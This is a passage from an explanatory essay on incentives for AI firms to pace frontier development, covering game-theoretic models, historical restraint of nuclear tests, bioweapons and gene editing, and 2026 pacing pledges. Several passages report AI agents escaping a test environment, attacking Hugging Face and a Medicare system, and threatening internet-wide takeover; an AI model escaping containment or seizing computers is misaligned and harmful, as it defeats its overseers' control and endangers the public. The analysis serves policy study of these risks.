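A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up more than it would if both slowed. It loses (1 − *g*)α from its own slower progress, and its rival doesn't slow down to offset any of that loss. It still avoids the hazard while its lead lasts, because it alone determines where the frontier is. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if *h* is greater than (1 − *g*)α.

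With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0:

| Effective hazard, *h* | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | 0.5 to 1.0 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

Here, a pair of strategies is "stable" only if neither firm has a reason to change its strategy in any position the two could reach, including positions where one is ahead. This is a stricter test than in a one-move game.

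The middle range is a trust dilemma. It is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45, which is too low for pacing when *g* is 0.5, would then be high enough to rule out universal racing. More patient firms are at least as willing to pace, because they give more weight to dangers that arise late in a race.

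Threats don't change the lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh show that even if any cheating would set off a permanent race, firms can keep pacing only if each does at least as well by pacing as by racing.

### A leader that slows down

The numerical example is in the middle range, with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. The leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival has a capability of 0.1. The leader slows to the speed of safety, 0.5, while the rival races at speed 1 and catches up after 0.2 units of time.

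The leader's profit stays flat while the rival catches up, because the gain from the leader's own progress (2 × 0.5) offsets the loss from the rival's progress (1 × 1). Whether the slowdown was worthwhile depends on what the rival does next.

| What the leader does | What the rival does after catching up | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races immediately | Never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slows, then races again | Keeps racing | 0.3396 |
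| Slows and keeps pacing | Slows too | 0.3699 |

The payoffs are total discounted profits, measured against the leader's initial rate of profit. The first two are Fudenberg and Koh's figures, and the third follows from their formulas. In both slowdowns, the leader earns about 0.150 before the rival catches up. From then on, joint pacing is worth 0.400 and joint racing 0.345. Discounting these later profits to the start multiplies them by 0.549, so the total is 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.400 = 0.370 if the rival slows, and 0.340 if it doesn't.

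A leader that slows down gives up its lead whether or not its rival follows. If the rival slows too, the leader gets lasting safety, and its payoff is 7% higher than from racing. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets only a brief period of safety and loses 1.5%. On these figures, slowing has the higher expected payoff if the leader thinks its rival is more than 17% likely to follow. A firm could slow down first without much trust in its rival, provided it could see the rival's response and resume racing at once.

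But only a leading firm can reduce the danger by slowing down. If two racing firms are level and one slows down, the other keeps advancing the frontier at full speed. The firm that slowed loses profit, and the danger is unchanged.

Firms can also start slowing too late. If the hazard is constant at 0.9, two equally advanced firms beyond the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. A longer pause would sacrifice too much growth while the existing systems remained dangerous. With *g* = 0.5, firms reach this point after racing past the threshold for only 0.12 units of time. They would then keep racing indefinitely, though both would have preferred to pace from the start.

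### Hidden models

In the analysis so far, each firm could see the other's capability immediately. Real companies develop and test models for some time before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh assume each model stays hidden for a fixed lag, *L*, before its developer deploys it. A firm that cheats on joint pacing can then race unseen and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Once the rival notices, it races too, but the lead remains because neither firm can exceed a speed of 1.

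At low hazard, pacing fails however short the lag is. At high hazard, it can survive any lag, because the danger alone deters a firm from racing ahead. In the middle range, if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. For a constant hazard, cheating is worth

(1 − e^(−*cL*))/*c* + e^(−*cL*)/(*c* + (1 − *g*)β), where *c* = *r* − α + β*g* + *h*.

The first term is the profit before the rival notices, and the second is the profit afterwards. The maximum lag is the value of *L* that makes cheating worth exactly as much as pacing, which is 0.4 in the example.

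| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

These lags are hard to convert into months. If firms discounted profits at 30% a year, a discount rate of 3 would make one unit of time ten years long, and the limit at a hazard of 0.9 would be about six years. But profits would then grow by only about 10% a year during a race, which is unrealistically slow for a leading AI company. The table is more useful for showing how steeply the limit falls as the danger falls. Firms that consider the risk only moderate need to detect cheating very quickly.

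Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest embedding outside evaluators, such as METR, in companies to track their unreleased models. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei's version would give evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, transparency helps only if the rival learns what the evaluators see. Evaluators who reported only to the company might catch safety problems but would not help the rival learn of its progress sooner.

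Good transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. If there is any lag in seeing what the other firm does, racing is still a Nash equilibrium for two evenly matched firms, however high the hazard, because neither can lower the risk by slowing down alone. Something has to persuade them both to slow down at the same time.

More transparency can even backfire, up to a point. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, a firm that stops can never restart, so each firm would rather stop second. Each also suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms might stop at once or race to disaster. Somewhat faster detection can then make things worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes attractive again,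 since the rival will soon follow.

A model can be dangerous before its developer deploys it, as became obvious in 2026, but the account of hidden models assumes otherwise. Holland & Knight report that about 95% of the agents that escaped in the Hugging Face incident were running an internal OpenAI research model. If hidden models are dangerous, a firm that cheats faces some of the risk sooner, which makes cheating less tempting, but everyone else also faces that risk sooner without knowing about it.

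### More than two firms

More than two companies are building frontier AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, no firm goes beyond a certain level of capability. This limit still applies with more than two firms if each can see immediately when another has stopped for good. The last firm still building prefers to stop at the limit, the firm that stops before it expects this, and the same reasoning extends back to the first firm to stop. The argument requires every firm to be rational and to know that the others are, and it fails if even one company will not stop.

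*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, is less optimistic. In Gan's model, each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The companies compete for commercial leadership, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. A company that speeds up improves its own chance of winning but counts only its own share of the danger it adds, so with three companies, each ignores two-thirds of that danger.

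| Companies | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule sets the same share for every company, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. Under this rule, the final stage of development, from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, takes 69 months instead of 18.

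If only one of the three companies slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule would achieve. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that three racing companies would spend 50% on capability. If the starting chance is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. Gan's companies also choose one share and keep it, so none can slow down on condition that the others follow. Pacing works in Fudenberg and Koh's model because companies can make their slowdown conditional. The 27% therefore applies better to a company that commits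 itself unconditionally than to one that responds to its rivals.

UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes Gan's model, in which competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to investing in safety and moving more cautiously. The slower race can leave all of them better off. But the response depends on the size of the commercial prize. If the prize is small, rivals may speed up when one company slows slightly.

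Gan also considers a remedy that goes further than letting rivals see how capable an AI model is. If every company published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies tend to publish late and keep some findings secret. Foreign rivals could also read the papers, which Gan's model leaves out.

### Safety research and uncertain risk

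Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot change how fast safety improves, but real companies do much of the safety research themselves, using chips that could go to other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a reference case in which a company spends 50% of its computing power on capability, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. A company that slowed down could move some computing power from capability to safety. This would speed up safety progress and, in the model, make pacing easier to sustain. But because a higher safety threshold protects both firms, each would be tempted to leave the research to the other.

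Better safety may also lead companies to go faster. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% leads them to increase their capability work from 50% to 75%, the maximum then possible. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only from 75% to about 54%. The two models' results differ partly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can stay on a threshold where there is no risk, while every pace of development in Gan's model carries some risk.

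Nobody knows where such a threshold is, or how high the hazard would be beyond it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies rules for pacing AI when it is uncertain how productive safety research will be. A regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay only if it knows the minimum rate at which the research will produce results. Otherwise, either the risk or the delay may exceed its limit.

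Disagreement about the risk can also end pacing between firms. Suppose the true constant hazard is 0.9 but one firm believes it is 0.4. That firm values joint racing at 0.417 and joint pacing at 0.400, so it races. The other firm may be unable to prevent the danger even if it estimates the hazard correctly. Pacing therefore depends on the more optimistic firm, as in the unilateralist's curse.

### People outside the firms

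In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account. Leaving those losses out makes the model a cleaner test of whether self-interest alone can sustain pacing, but it also means that the firms can choose a pace that suits them both and is terrible for everyone else.

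At a low constant hazard of 0.4, with the other figures unchanged, both firms prefer racing to pacing, so neither would want to sign even a perfectly enforceable agreement to pace. The chance of disaster would be 33% in the first unit of time, and if they kept racing, disaster would eventually be certain. The firms accept this because they discount the distant future and earn large profits before the disaster. Abstainers face the same disaster but may get none of the profits.

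Firms could choose pacing over racing if each had to pay a fixed sum for the damage when disaster struck. At a hazard of 0.4, the expected payment from racing, after discounting, would be 0.4/3.4, or about 12% of that sum. Both firms would prefer pacing if the sum exceeded about 14% of what they would earn in one unit of time at their initial rate of profit. A sum this modest would be enough because the firms only slightly prefer racing at this hazard. But the threat of payment works only if the firms survive to pay, so it is much better suited to preventing accidents like the Medicare breach than human extinction.

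Cooperation between the firms can also endanger outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions in the middle range, both firms can earn more than they would from safe pacing by taking turns racing while the other waits. This requires a discount rate low enough that *r* + *h* is less than α, which isn't the case in their numerical example. The arrangement that is best for the firms then exposes everyone else to a risk that safe pacing would avoid.

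Even when firms slow down together, they keep building. The frontier rises with the safety threshold, so a person who wants nobody to build superintelligence would still see it arrive, only later and more safely. In the earlier model, where stopping is permanent, competing firms always take the technology at least as far as a profitable monopolist would.

Customers have no say in the pace either, and some want better AI sooner. This is one reason agreements between rivals to slow down are suspect under competition law. Holland & Knight warns that explicit pacing agreements raise serious questions under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, because they may count as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't need an explicit agreement, since each slows down only because it expects the other to respond.

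## What earlier technologies show

AI companies have had little practice in slowing down together, but governments and scientists have held back other technologies. Those cases help test the claim that somebody always builds a useful but dangerous technology and everyone else then has to live with it. If that were true, abstainers would have little hope.

Nick Bostrom generalizes this claim in his "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological work more or less stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that technology could provide. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before anyone built a helicopter, and that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane foresaw genetic enhancement in 1923. Technical abilities also tend to become easier to acquire,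 so a small group that wants a technology may be enough to develop it.

The physicist Michael Nielsen disputes the conjecture in *Which Future?* (2026), arguing that the number of possible designs grows so quickly that people will never invent most of them. Sandberg accepts this but thinks it doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns significant abilities and not every possible gadget. Superintelligence would surely count as significant. But the conjecture sets no deadline, so a 200-year ban would be consistent with it and would satisfy most abstainers alive today.

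### Nuclear tests in the atmosphere

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it administered on behalf of the United Nations. The bomb was expected to yield 6 megatons but yielded 15, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Nielsen explains that the designers had expected the lithium-7 in the bomb to stay inert, but it turned into tritium, a fuel for nuclear fusion.

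The fallout reached people who had no part in the programme. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) recounts that American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, but did not reach the people of the contaminated atolls Rongelap and Uterik until two days after the explosion. A Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, was 14 miles outside the US Navy's declared danger area. The Navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health, and nobody had warned the crew. All 23 men developed acute radiation sickness and one died within seven months, according to a dental case report, *Management Considerations for Tooth Extraction in a 70-Year-Old Survivor*. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* notes that scientists found traces of the fallout as far away as Australia, India and Europe.

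In April 1954, Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop American nuclear tests, or at least to secure precautions and compensation. American officials called their suggestions "eminently reasonable" but continued testing. The United States paid Japan $2 million in January 1955, but did not compensate the islanders exposed to fallout from the Bravo test until the mid-1960s.

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could use a moratorium to catch up by breaking it, an argument AI builders would recognise. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the next month exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the most powerful ever tested.

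Their 1963 treaty, usually called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, lasted much longer. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground if the radioactive debris stays within the testing country's borders, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains. Each side could detect atmospheric tests with its own instruments. A ban on underground tests would have required inspections, and the two sides could not agree on how many. They also gave up little, because they could keep developing weapons through underground tests, which account for about three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history.

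Scientists outside the weapons programmes helped bring about the treaty. Joseph Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project without stopping the bomb, but he went on to publish an analysis that contradicted American denials of harm from Bravo. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. Nielsen credits those meetings with helping make the nuclear treaties possible. Rotblat therefore seems to have achieved more by organising other people than by resigning.

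France and China refused to sign. From 1966 France tested bombs in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, mainly at Mururoa, about 6,000 km from the Australian mainland. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, although Australia had let Britain test atomic bombs on its territory in the 1950s. According to *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the court issued an interim order in June 1973 telling France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, never appeared, and held two more series of tests.

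In 1974 France announced that it would move its nuclear tests underground. The judges then decided by nine votes to six that France's public statements were legally binding and that Australia's claim no longer had a purpose, according to the court's summary of the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974). They reached the same result in New Zealand's case and never ruled on whether atmospheric testing was illegal. The lawsuit may have led France to stop sooner. But the French foreign minister reportedly said that his country now had the technology to continue testing underground, so France gave up atmospheric tests when it no longer needed them.

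China, which the treaty did not bind, carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980, but the treaty had ended most of the fallout. Japan's Ministry of the Environment puts the average yearly radiation dose from tritium at 7.2 microsieverts in 1962 and 0.01 in 1999. Tritium loses half its radioactivity about every 12 years, which accounts for only an eightfold drop. Much of the remaining drop came from tritium dispersing into the oceans, but continued tests on the scale of 1962 would have kept adding more.

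A 1996 treaty bans underground nuclear tests too, but nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it before it takes effect have not done so. Even so, countries have carried out fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, six of them by North Korea, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). This restraint could still break down. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said his country would do so only if Washington went first, which sounds like a trust dilemma. At the end of August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that one test could set off others, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

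### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of American stocks without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same. The decision also served American interests. The United States had nuclear weapons, and its officials doubted that biological weapons would be reliable on a battlefield. They also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

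The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it created no inspection body. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own programme. Part of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

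Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and thought the Americans were hiding their work better. If Soviet leaders agreed, the American renunciation did little to build trust, because they had no way to check it. But officials who wanted to continue the Soviet program also had a motive to believe the Americans were cheating.

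The Soviet biological weapons programme harmed people who had no say in it. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the deaths. Western governments learned much about the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

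The convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union for well over a decade. It did better at making the weapons disreputable. No country now openly claims a right to them, and none has used them on a large scale in war since 1945. Sandberg thinks the taboo has helped to limit their spread, but expects the danger to grow. Countries negotiated for years over adding inspections to the convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

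The American decision was nevertheless probably sound. Soviet cheating left the United States exposed to a terrible weapon, but an American stockpile of the same weapon would have offered little protection. The United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, whereas a country that abstained from superintelligence might have no comparable substitute.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that could cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

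In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One might give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied, although the letter had no legal force.

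The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched its estimated risk. For more dangerous experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The participants also advised against a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

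Several things made the pause easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the work, and many of the leading researchers knew one another. These researchers depended on public grants and published their results, so a violator would have found it hard to claim credit. Laboratory workers were also likely to be the first people infected, so they had a selfish reason to be cautious. The pause was short, and those who observed it could expect to resume their work.

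The public had little say at Asilomar, but some people gained more influence later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months. It let them resume in 1977 under local safety rules, and residents accepted a risk that they could help control.

Genentech was founded in 1976 to sell products made using the new technique, and its genetically engineered insulin reached patients in 1982. The NIH rules did not bind private companies without federal funding, although many said they would follow them. The NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s as researchers gained experience and the feared epidemics did not occur. Soviet scientists used the same methods to try to improve their biological weapons. Asilomar is therefore a good example of pacing a technology, but it is discouraging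 for anyone who wanted to prevent genetic engineering altogether.

### Human germline editing

Germline editing means altering eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations can inherit the change. It became much more practical after scientists developed CRISPR, a relatively cheap gene-editing tool, in 2012. An international summit in 2015 concluded that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to produce children until the method was safe and had broad public support. That year the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials, and it has renewed the ban since.

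He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist working in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. The embryos did not have HIV, and doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection, so the children took on the risks of an experimental procedure for little benefit. They could not consent, and they may pass the changes on to children of their own.

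Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for illegal medical practice. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. He left prison in 2022 and returned to gene-editing research.

Restraint survived this violation. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), a survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, found that 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. But demand may be growing. In 2025 several American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were working towards embryo editing, while professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. If even one country let a clinic operate, parents could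 travel there.

### How advanced AI compares

The four technologies differ in ways that affect how far their history applies to AI.

| Technology | Capable actors | Can outsiders see a violation? | Commercial and military value | Would one violation harm everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Five states by 1964 | Yes, easily | No commercial value; high military value, mostly available underground | Slightly, through fallout |
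| Biological weapons | Many states | Often not | No commercial value; doubtful military value | Possibly, if the disease spread |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | A limited number of laboratories | Usually once the work was published | Little commercial value yet; uncertain military value | Scientists feared so, but it didn't happen |
| Germline editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Often not until a birth | Limited commercial value so far; little military value | No, mainly the child and descendants |
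| Advanced AI | A few firms at the frontier, with others months behind | Large data centres, but not what runs inside them | Very high commercial value; potentially very high military value | Yes, in the case of a catastrophic loss of control |

AI development most resembles nuclear testing in the small number of leading builders, the military rivalry and the harm that crosses borders. The Partial Test Ban Treaty worked largely because it let countries keep testing weapons underground, which limited fallout. Developers could similarly test dangerous AI agents only on isolated computers. But National Security Archive records show that underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to keep them offline. Containment would also do little against a superintelligence able to defeat it. Seismometers around the world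 can detect a nuclear test, whereas a company can train or test a model without its rivals knowing.

In that respect AI is closer to biological weapons. The same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, and the same data centre can serve ordinary customers or train a dangerous model. Outsiders may also depend on the responsible organisation to admit an accident. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI much sooner than the world learned the truth about Sverdlovsk, but still too late to limit the intrusion. AI is harder to give up because the incentives to build it are stronger. Nixon gave up biological weapons that his officials thought had limited use, whereas many officials and executives expect advanced AI to bring great wealth and power.

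Some of the people building AI have asked for a slowdown, as some recombinant DNA researchers did. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported Dario Amodei's call to pace AI development. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares this with Asilomar and argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do. Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for market dominance ahead of planned stock market listings, and President Trump had rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. Berg's colleagues agreed to pause two years before Genentech existed, whereas AI companies would be pausing when their investors already expect a return.

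Of the four technologies, germline editing is the least similar to advanced AI. He Jiankui's violation harmed a few children, and prosecutors could act afterwards. If the first violation of a ban on superintelligence led to human extinction, nobody would be left to prosecute. A rule that most people obey is therefore good enough for some technologies but not for others. Governments can punish and learn from many actual AI harms, including the Medicare breach, but they could not do so after extinction, the danger for which abstainers most want a ban.

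Bans have a similarly mixed record in Sandberg's survey. They tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong reasons to want it, or when many parties are involved. Frontier AI needs expensive infrastructure, which makes a ban easier, but the demand for it and the number of interested parties make one harder. As computing gets cheaper and open models catch up, the infrastructure needed for any given capability will shrink. A ban on AI would therefore have its best chance while only a few companies can reach the frontier.

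### Forgotten cases and easy ones

Four cases are too few to show how often restraint succeeds, so defenders of restraint have compiled longer lists. Grace disputes inevitability by arguing that the world pursues surprisingly few of the technologies it could. She names nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning and several kinds of medical research as valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have slowed. In one of her examples, the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

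She also questions how strong economic pressure is. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Nobody was trying to stop the drug, so the delay shows that demand does not guarantee rapid development.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas adds more cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb never got past the design stage. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

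The abandoned nuclear programmes are probably the best evidence that building a powerful technology is not inevitable, because many governments wanted the bomb and some were able to build it. But they are poor evidence that refusal protects anyone. Most states did not build nuclear weapons, yet they would still suffer in a nuclear war between those that did, and several of the states that gave up the bomb relied on an ally's arsenal.

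Maas warns that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that governments built, while abandoned plans disappear into archives. Later observers may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. But people can also overestimate restraint, because a list of unbuilt technologies can easily fill up with projects that were too expensive, did not work or had few customers. Sandberg thinks bans on human cloning have held simply because hardly anyone wants to clone people. The historical record also cannot include a failure of restraint that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

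To avoid counting easy cases, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for actors who expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not fall directly on them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, with an estimated value of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But that value would be spread across the world, so no single company could collect it as profit the way an AI company can.

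The four main cases do not fully pass this test either, because none required a government or an industry to permanently give up something it badly wanted and could not replace. The nuclear powers moved their testing underground, the United States had more effective weapons than biological ones, and biologists paused for only a few months. People who want healthy children can usually screen embryos instead of editing them.

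Grace would reply that easy cases are the right comparison if superintelligence would be disastrous for its own builder. Demand for a technology can also change. American officials lost interest in biological weapons partly because they thought harder about what such weapons would do. But Maas points out that governments and firms found it easier to abandon technologies that needed years of work before turning a profit, whereas AI companies can sell each improved model.

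## Making restraint binding on others

People who refuse to build advanced AI can restrain others only if builders accept limits or someone can enforce them. The main ways to set such limits differ in whom they bind, whether those parties consented, and how closely builders must be monitored.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Did they agree? | What somebody must observe, and how quickly | Main weakness |
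|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledge | Firms that sign | Yes | Rivals' unreleased models, within weeks or months | Nobody goes first, or a firm drops the pledge |
| National law | Firms in one country | Some may not | Training and internal use, before each new model | Foreign builders carry on |
| Treaty with verification | Member states and their firms | States yes, firms perhaps not | Chips and what they compute, within days or weeks | Hidden chips, or no will to punish a breach |
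| Denial of chips | The targeted state, and often third countries | No | Sales, resale and remote rental, before a large cluster exists | Smuggling and home-made chips |
| Threatened sabotage | Any state seeking dominance through AI | No | A rival's project, before it succeeds | Misjudgement and war |
| Coalition of non-builders | Its members, then the builders they put pressure on | Members yes, builders no | Trade in chips and chipmaking equipment, over years | Slow effects and retaliation |

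AI companies and governments tried several of these in the second half of 2026, starting with pledges.

### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge is a promise to slow down if others do. It means little until its makers specify who must join, what counts as slowing down and how anyone would know. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has never acted on the promise. The conditions are hard to apply, because nobody can measure such a chance and a company can always doubt that its rival is careful enough.

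A pledge could instead take effect only once a fixed number of named companies had signed, so that a company would lose nothing by signing first. If each of five companies had an 80% chance of signing, independently of the others, a pledge that required all five would have a 33% chance of taking effect. Requiring only four would raise the chance to 74%, but it might leave one company free to keep building advanced AI, probably the one least worried about the danger.

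Martin thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their position as a prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if they would slow down once they had that assurance, they are in a trust dilemma instead. It's unclear whether they would, because both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell in the week they called for a slowdown.

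### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei of Anthropic took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not explain how he reached those figures.

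Amodei had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan would slow development without halting it, and had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
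2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. That step alone slows nobody down, because evaluators can reveal that a company has broken a limit only if the company has accepted one. The limits are in the other two steps, and Anthropic could take neither alone.

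Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right. Donald Trump was against it. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would end America's competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

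The companies had therefore offered to restrain themselves only under conditions that the two governments alone could meet, and both governments had other priorities. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

### The White House accord

The companies got something close to self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the firms as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the one-page document as voluntary.

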